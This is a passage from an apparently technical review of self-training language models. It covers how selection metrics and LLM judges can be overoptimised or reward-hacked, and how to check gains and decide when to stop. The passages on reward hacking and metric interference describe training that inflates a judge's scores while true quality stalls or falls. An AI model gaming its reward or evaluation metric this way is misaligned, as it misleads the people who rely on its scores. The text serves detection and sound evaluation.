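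| Proofs, more independent parts | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.096 |
| Proofs, fewer named results | 0.056 | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.165 | – |
| Formulas, exact match | 68.2 | 70.1 | 72.5 | 74.1 | 74.9 |

The proof scores all peaked in the second or third round and then fell. The score that fell was the one used for selection, so overoptimisation cannot explain the drop. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned the most common ways to improve a proof, leaving narrower or noisier examples for later rounds. Their explanation would account for a plateau better than a fall.

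More ambitious rewriting may have caused part of the fall. For proofs with fewer named results, the share of problems with a valid rewrite dropped from 46% in round 2 to 37% in round 3. The stopping rule also affects the shape of the curves, because Ahuja and colleagues trained until the validation score declined. Each run was therefore likely to end on a bad round, and nobody knows whether another round would have recovered the loss.

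The formula model improved in all four rounds and then levelled off. On a second set of spreadsheets, its scores in later rounds stayed between 68.9% and 69.2%. This was only partly self-training, because the model generated just the rejected answers. The chosen answers always came from the dataset, and a fixed external target like this makes it harder for the model to drift.

Gains levelled off partly because the training signal shrank. As the model improved, it reproduced more of the reference formulas exactly, and Xie discarded these outputs because they offered no contrast. However, the share of generated formulas that ran but gave a wrong result fell only from 11.5% to 9.9%, so useful pairs had not run out. Xie also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last round, which alone could have made that round's gain smaller.

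Incorrect labels did more harm than repetition. The original method, SPIN, treats every formula that differs from the reference as wrong, even when it gives the same result, so it might reject A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 in one example and prefer it in another. Performance under SPIN began to fall after the first round, but the gains continued when Xie gave less weight to pairs whose formulas gave the same result.

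### Evidence against inevitable decline

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* provides stronger evidence that repetition alone doesn't necessarily make a model worse. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing. The paper's experiments with seven personality traits isolate the effect of repetition because each new model learned from outputs that no metric had selected.

With ordinary fine-tuning, traits mostly stayed level or faded. One mystical, emotional style lasted for 20 cycles without becoming stronger. Of 270 runs on free-form documents, only 12 amplified a trait by at least 15 points out of 100, the researchers' threshold. Amplification was also sensitive to small changes in the setup. Superstitious optimism grew in a run that began with 24 examples and faded in one that began with 26. When a trait grew, the text usually became less coherent, and one model ended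 up replying almost entirely in emojis.

DPO gave the opposite result when each cycle continued from the previous model, the arrangement closest to Wu and colleagues'. Traits grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme. But this experiment probably exaggerates the danger for ordinary self-training, because the chosen answers came from the newest model and the rejected ones from the original, so training treated every change since the start as an improvement. When both answers come from the same model, a trait they share largely cancels out, and it grows only if the metric tends to favour it.

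Together with the formula results, this suggests that decline can be avoided, at least over a few rounds. The risk is highest when a flawed signal has the same bias in every round and each round builds on the last.

### Explaining the Prometheus and ROUGE runs

In the third round with Prometheus, scores were nearly flat on MT-Bench but still rising on AlpacaEval. A shrinking signal should slow progress on both tests. Progress on AlpacaEval may have begun to slow, since the 13B model gained less than in the second round, but the 7B model gained slightly more. MT-Bench has so few questions that its flat scores could also be due to chance, or longer answers could be hiding a small decline.

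These runs show no clear sign of overoptimisation. GPT-4o graded both tests, and its scores did not fall as the models trained on Prometheus's preferences. But GPT-4o's scores would not reveal an error that it shares with Prometheus. If both overrated a confident tone, the training metric and the benchmark scores would rise together, and only human readers or factual checks would reveal the problem.

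A low correlation between ROUGE overlap and quality is enough to explain why the models trained with ROUGE gained so little, but not why their scores fell in the third round, if that fall was real. Side effects of DPO alone probably did not cause the fall, because the Prometheus runs used the same loop and kept improving on AlpacaEval. The side effects could still have contributed, since the Prometheus runs may have improved only because a better signal produced gains large enough to outweigh them.

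Sharpening and overoptimisation are both consistent with the ROUGE runs, since in both cases overlap rises while quality stalls or falls. They are hard to distinguish when the metric is agreement among the model's own answers. Sharpening would leave the model with answers it already favoured at the start, whereas overoptimisation could produce something new, such as generic text full of common words, which overlaps with almost anything. The benchmark scores from each round are not enough to tell the two apart or to rule out chance. That would take repeated runs and a comparison of the final model's answers with a large sample from the original model.

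## Checking that a gain is real and deciding when to stop

The result should not be graded by the metric that selected the training data or by a closely related one. Selection favours answers the metric overrates as well as answers that are good. Suppose twelve candidates are equally good and a judge's grades have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The top scorer will then look about 0.8 points better than average, though it is no better than the others. Daheim and Gurevych note that picking the answer with the highest expected utility is optimal only for the utility function in use.

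### Metric bias in translation

Translation researchers have measured this effect most carefully, because they can compare many automatic metrics with human ratings. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) call it metric bias in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They found that neural metrics rate MBR translations more highly than human raters do, so an apparent improvement may come from reward hacking.

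*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term metric interference for any case where the same metric, or a related one, is used both to shape a model's output and to grade it. The metrics tested included Prometheus 2 7B, the judge in Wu and colleagues' self-training runs. A 7-billion-parameter translation model produced 20 candidate English translations of each Chinese sentence, and MBR picked one with each metric. In the table, chrF counts shared character sequences, InstructScore is another LLM judge, and higher is better in every column.

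| Selection by | chrF | COMET | Prometheus | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| COMET | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
| Prometheus | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

Selecting with either Prometheus or InstructScore raised the Prometheus grade, by half a point out of five in the case of Prometheus, while COMET and chrF fell. A researcher who selected with one LLM judge and checked with the other would have reported a gain that neither translation metric showed. The comparison included no human ratings, so it doesn't establish which pair of metrics was right. But in a 2024 translation competition, a system that used COMET for MBR came first on automatic metrics in all eleven language pairs, and human raters did not rank it first in all of them.

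Average scores hide much of the distortion. For English to Chinese, Pombal and colleagues compared a large and a small model, both without selection, and found that COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of translations. When the improvement came from COMET selection rather than from a larger model, the two metrics moved in opposite directions on about a third of translations, mostly with COMET rising and chrF falling.

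Switching to a different metric does not fully solve the problem, because the new metric has to be accurate as well as independent. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric's ranking of the competition systems matched the human ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect. COMET scored 0.828 even though it had been used for selection, three other neural metrics scored about 0.82, and chrF scored 0.596. Crude metrics that count words or characters are therefore not accurate enough. Their correction uses other metrics' scores to predict the score COMET would have given a translation. It matched COMET overall (0.828) and did slightly better among the strongest systems (0.685 against 0.678).

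In self-training, the metric influences the model's outputs only through training, and Pombal and colleagues expect this to distort scores less than using the metric to select answers directly. They tested a similar case by training a small Gemma model on 80,000 translation pairs, chosen from 10 million either at random or by one of three metrics. On each metric, the best-scoring model was the one trained on the pairs that metric had chosen. But all three models also had higher BLEU scores than the model trained on random pairs (23.1 to 26.2, compared with 21.7), so the gain was probably real and only the ranking of the three metrics was in doubt. They did not test preference training. If it behaves the same way, grading Wu and colleagues' models with Prometheus would show the right direction of change but exaggerate its size.

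### Judges related to the training data

An LLM judge can favour a model without having selected its training data, if the two are related. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained copies of one model on answers from different teachers, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, then had both teachers judge the students against each other. For each student, they calculated

$$\frac{W_{\text{own}} - \overline{W}}{\overline{W}}$$

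where $W_{\text{own}}$ is its win rate according to its own teacher and $\overline{W}$ is the average of the two judges' win rates. The leakage score is the mean over the two students. At a score of 20%, a student that wins half its comparisons on average would win 60% according to its own teacher and 40% according to the other.

| Link between training data and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
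| Same model family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same model family, different series | 2.8% |
| Judge only chose between answers, for DPO | 5.2% |

These figures are for Mistral-7B with GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers. The DPO row is the closest to self-training, and it shows much less bias than copying a teacher's answers. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the teachers, the score was close to zero. The measure compares two judges and can't detect a preference they share, so that score may be less reassuring than it looks.

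The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it is biased is unlikely to help. In a later test, rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Rewording the judge's prompt did not reduce GPT-4's bias on human-labelled comparisons, but calibrating its verdicts on a separate set of examples reduced the bias from 17.8 points to 7.3.

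Wu and colleagues' starting models had learned from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and GPT-4o graded them. This link between the models and their grader is probably harmless, since it exists both before and after self-training. The link between GPT-4o and Prometheus matters more. Wu and colleagues list Prometheus among judges trained on stronger models' gradings, so it may share the GPT-4 family's grading preferences.

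Regrading saved answers with a judge from another company is an easy way to check a gain. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) did this for a system that improves its prompts, not its weights. On 12 held-out tasks, the gain was 0.069 with judges from the original family and 0.129 with Claude Opus 4.8. One of the researchers also labelled 48 examples without seeing the judges' decisions, and Claude agreed with 91.1% of the relevance labels and 80.0% of the factual support labels. The samples are small, but if the gain had come only from the original judge family's preferences, it should have shrunk under Claude.

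### The human study

Wu and colleagues also asked people. Four volunteers each compared 60 pairs of answers, spread evenly over four experiments, which makes 60 comparisons per experiment. They saw the two answers in random order and could call them equal. Two of the experiments set the 13B models after three rounds of self-training against their common starting point:

| Trained model | Wins | Draws | Losses |
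|---|---|---|---|
| MBR selection | 28 (46.7%) | 26 (43.3%) | 6 (10.0%) |
| Best-of-N selection | 20 (33.3%) | 33 (55.0%) | 7 (11.7%) |

A sign test ignores the draws and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven in either direction. That is about once in 5,000 tries for 28 to 6, and about once in 50 for 20 to 7. These volunteers therefore judged both trained models better than the starting model.

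The study does not establish that MBR training beats best-of-N training. Nobody compared the two trained models directly. In 60 comparisons each against the starting model, the MBR model led by 22 and the best-of-N model by 13. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical error from testing on a limited sample) of about 12. The automatic benchmarks favour MBR, and the volunteers' verdicts are consistent with that but add little evidence.

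The study shows that the gain was not wholly an artefact of GPT-4o's grading, but Wu and colleagues go too far when they write that it rules out reward hacking in their experiments. Part of the gain could still be an artefact, because the volunteers compared only the last round with the start. The trained model could still have won 28 to 6 even if the third round had made it worse than the second. From the numbers, it also appears that only one volunteer judged each pair, so agreement between volunteers can't be measured. The MBR-trained model's longer answers may also have swayed them.

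A study of this size cannot track a run's progress from round to round. If one round improves the model enough that it wins 55% of decided comparisons, reliably detecting the gain takes about 780 of them, or about 1,500 comparisons in total if half are draws. An automatic judge therefore has to do the routine monitoring, while people check the judge and the final model.

### How large a difference has to be

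For a win rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts, a rough standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and a win rate of 9%, the formula gives a standard error of 1.0 percentage point. It treats each prompt as a plain win or loss, whereas AlpacaEval averages probabilities and corrects for length, so the true standard error will differ somewhat but be of similar size. The standard error of the difference between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, about 1.4 points here. A difference of less than twice its standard error could easily be chance.

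Here are the changes in AlpacaEval win rate from self-training with Prometheus and MBR, with rough standard errors calculated this way:

| Change | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Start to round 1 | +0.50 ± 1.1 | +2.56 ± 1.5 |
| Round 1 to round 2 | +1.54 ± 1.2 | +3.10 ± 1.6 |
| Round 2 to round 3 | +1.64 ± 1.4 | +1.40 ± 1.8 |
| Start to round 3 | +3.68 ± 1.3 | +7.06 ± 1.6 |

Both overall changes are at least twice their standard errors, while none of the six single-round changes is. There is therefore good evidence that three rounds helped, but only weak evidence about which round helped or whether progress was slowing.

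MT-Bench is even less precise because it has only 80 first-turn questions. If the grades have a standard deviation of two points across questions, the standard error of a model's average is 0.22, so the third-round gains of 0.02 and 0.03 are too small to distinguish from noise. Wu and colleagues took the median of three gradings per answer, which reduces the randomness in the judge's grades but not the error from having so few questions.

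Both models answer the same prompts, and hard prompts tend to be hard for both, so the analysis should pair their results by averaging the difference on each prompt. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the standard error of a one-round change near 9% from 1.4 points to 1.0, and with a correlation of 0.8 it reduces it to about 0.6. Pairing requires the result for every prompt, which published averages leave out.

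Another form of pairing is to compare each round's model directly with the previous round's. *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (2025) did this with Prometheus as the judge. In round 4, two of its models, Llama-8B and Granite-8B, won fewer than half of their comparisons with their round 3 versions. Comparing only with the starting model can miss such a setback, because a model that has improved a lot since the start can get slightly worse and still win easily.

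More prompts and better pairing do not account for chance variation in training. A second run with another random seed would draw other candidates and produce a slightly different model. The variance of a measured gain is roughly the variance due to the test questions plus the variance due to the run, and only repeated runs reduce the second part. Wu and colleagues report a single run per setting. With three runs each, they could have estimated the uncertainty in the difference between MBR and best-of-N training with this source of error included.

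A relative percentage can make a chance difference look like a real gain. *What Is Missing* (2026) reports that its method of rating answers raised the win rate by a relative 3.79% over numerical ratings. On 1,000 answers, the win rate was 52.0% with its method, 50.1% with numerical ratings and 49.9% with a random baseline. Each has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the paper acknowledges that the difference was not statistically significant.

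Picking the highest-scoring checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) inflates its score. If four checkpoints are equally good and each score has a standard error of one point, the highest score will on average be about one point too high. The final score should therefore come from prompts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint.

### Controls and what they rule out

A real difference in score can still have a dull explanation. Each control below tests one.

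| Control | Explanation it tests | In Wu and colleagues' study |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores for the candidates | Any further training would have helped | None reported |
| Flipped preference pairs | The metric's ranking is unrelated to quality | None reported |
| Supervised training on as many prompts | More ordinary training data would do as well | Yes |
| Length-matched comparison | The judge is rewarding longer answers | AlpacaEval only |
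| Unrelated benchmarks | The gain came at the expense of other skills | Four benchmarks |

Random scores are a better baseline than flipped pairs for measuring how much a metric contributes. Flipped pairs push the model in the wrong direction, so the gap between normal and flipped training includes the harm done by flipping. If normal pairs gain three points, random pairs gain one and flipped pairs lose two, the metric accounts for two points of improvement, even though the gap between normal and flipped training is five. Flipping is still useful when the metric's signal is weak, because it roughly doubles the contrast. Chang and colleagues used random rewards, Jiang and colleagues used flipped pairs, and the metric passed both tests.

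A supervised training baseline needs to match more than the number of prompts. Wu and colleagues matched the prompts, but DPO made more weight updates per prompt than supervised training did. A second baseline with an equal number of updates would remove that difference.

AlpacaEval corrects for length using a statistical model of how length affects the judge's preferences. A more direct test is to tell the starting model to write answers as long as the trained model's and compare the two. If the trained model's lead vanishes, a one-line instruction would have produced the same gain. The unrelated benchmarks should test skills that the training prompts leave out, such as worked mathematics.

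### Signals for stopping

In one run, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions with rewards from a grading rubric and tracked a separate score on harder questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the separate score peaked at 31.2%. It then fell while the rubric score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the separate score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

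Selecting harder on a flawed metric does not always do damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a metric that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so selecting harder on it does no harm. The safe number of rounds therefore can't be fixed in advance and has to be found by measurement. Three rounds may also be too few to see a reversal. When *Better, Faster* (2026) extended its self-training runs from three rounds to five, two standard methods improved on medical questions and then declined.

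In a simple model from *Critical-State RL* (2026), the training score keeps rising after true quality starts to fall, so the choice of signal matters. Let $\theta$ measure the amount of training. The training score is $1 - e^{-\theta}$, and true quality is that score minus $c\theta$, where $c$ is a constant. Quality peaks when the slope of the training score equals $c$, at $\theta = -\ln c$. With $c = 0.15$, quality peaks at 0.565 around step 10 and drops to 0.449 by step 60, when the training score has reached 0.969.

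The paper then simulated 400 runs with noisy measurements, stopping each run after a limited number of checks without improvement. The average run stopped at step 9.2 with a quality of 0.560 when the checks used true quality, and at step 19.0 with a quality of 0.547 when they used the training score. Most of the benefit came from stopping at all, rather than from the choice of measure. But the training score in this model levels off by itself, which triggers the stop. If the score kept climbing, as it did in the medical run, the same rule could allow much more damage.

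In the *EvalStop* (2026) experiments on scheduling training jobs, stopping every job at a fixed point cut short 64.5% of the healthy ones. A plateau in the training loss did not distinguish a job that had started to overoptimise from one that was converging normally. A detector based on an outside evaluation wrongly stopped only 1.5% of healthy jobs, and 98.3% of its alarms were correct.

The most developed stopping rule comes from Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*. Their systems rewrite prompts and written skills and leave the weights alone, but they face the same two decisions: when to stop, and which earlier version to keep. After each round, the old and new versions attempt the same validation tasks. Each task gets $X = 1$ if only the new version solves it, $-1$ if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. A running tally starts at 1 and is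 multiplied for every task by

$$1 + \lambda(\varepsilon - X)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest average gain worth another round and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the tally reacts. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, a newly solved task multiplies the tally by 0.604, a newly failed one by 1.404 and an unchanged one by 1.004. The system stops when the tally passes 20. If nothing changes at all, that takes about 750 tasks, or four rounds with 200 tasks each.

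Yin and colleagues start a new tally every round, so that early successes don't hide a later stall. Worthwhile gains probably ended at the round where the largest tally began, so the system returns the version from just before that round. On SearchQA, a question-answering test, the rule stopped the run at round 4 of a planned 40 and returned the version from round 1. That version scored 82.43% on new questions, compared with 82.00% for the full run, and the shorter run used 91.6% fewer tokens.

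This rule is harder to apply to open-ended answers, because a judge comparing two similar models produces many wins and losses that cancel out. If wins and losses each make up 40% of comparisons, detecting a stall takes roughly 48,000 comparisons with a threshold of one point, and roughly 1,900 with a threshold of five. A self-training run of a few rounds can use paired comparisons and keep the two decisions separate, but it will usually have to rely on a less formal test.

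### A procedure for a run

The steps below are a recommendation drawn from this evidence. Researchers have tested parts of it, but not the whole procedure on self-training.

1. Test the metric before training on it. Let it rank candidates for about 400 prompts, and have an independent judge compare the top answer with the bottom one, since DPO will train on exactly those pairs. With 400 decided comparisons, the standard error is 2.5 points, so the judge should prefer the top answer at least 55% of the time. Also compare the top answer with a random candidate. Greedy decoding is too easy to beat.
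2. Set aside two groups of prompts, one for monitoring and one for a single final test. Choose a judge from a different model family than the selection metric, and check it against a few dozen human labels.
3. After every round, record the metric's score, the independent score, answer length, variety and the share of tied candidates.
4. Keep every checkpoint, and compare each new one with its predecessor and with the best so far on the same monitoring prompts.
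5. Stop when the independent score stalls while the metric's score still rises. Because one round is noisy, run one more to confirm if the budget allows. Then return to the checkpoint with the best independent score.
6. Run the final test once, on the chosen checkpoint and the starting model, with people judging a sample of the answers.

Variety needs more than one measure. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026) describes training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own output for eleven generations. Linking words such as "however" more than doubled and hedges rose by 44%, while question marks fell by 92% and parentheses by 57%. Someone counting only linking words would have thought the prose was getting richer and missed the decline in other constructions. Reading twenty answers from each round is a sensible addition to these counts.

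If the metric's score and the independent score both stall, continuing wastes computation but probably does little harm. A better metric or more varied candidates might restart progress. If the independent score rises while the metric's score is flat, there is no reason to stop.

### Applying it to the ROUGE run

The first step might have prevented the ROUGE run. Using ROUGE-1 to choose among finished answers worked little better than sampling a single answer at random, which suggests that a model could learn little from its rankings.

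If the run had gone ahead, the procedure would have kept the round 2 model, which scored best at both sizes on both tests. Stopping at the first bad result would have missed that model, because AlpacaEval win rates fell in round 1 before recovering. Wu and colleagues did not publish the average ROUGE score of each round's candidates, so we don't know whether the metric was still rising in round 3. The drops in round 3 are well within the sampling error, and a fresh set of prompts might well show that the round 2 and round 3 models perform equally. Keeping round 2 is still the sensible choice, since it has no downside and round 3 offered no gain to justify the risk.

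Under the same rule, the Prometheus run would keep round 3 and continue to a fourth round, because the AlpacaEval win rate was still rising at both sizes.
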